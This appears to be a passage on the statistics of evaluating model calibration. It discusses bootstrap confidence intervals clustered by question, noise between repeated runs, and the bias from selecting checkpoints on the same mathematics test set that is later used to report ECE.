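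Agnihotri and Kapoor compute uncertainty intervals by resampling the test problems 10,000 times and recomputing the difference in accuracy between two models on the same problems. They don't give such intervals for ECE, but the method suits differences in Brier score. The evaluator should keep all responses to one question together when resampling, since three responses to the same question are much less informative than responses to three different ones. Resampling doesn't capture every source of noise. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same saved model twice, its accuracy was 74.85% in one run and 73.90% in the other.

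Confidence intervals don't correct for choosing a model on the same questions used to report its results. Finlay and colleagues saved each model every 100 training steps, picked the version with the best combined rank in ECE and AUROC on their mathematics test set, and reported its ECE on that same set. A difference of 0.001 between two methods means very little when their versions were chosen this way. The results on the other three tests don't have this problem, because they used the version already chosen on the mathematics set.
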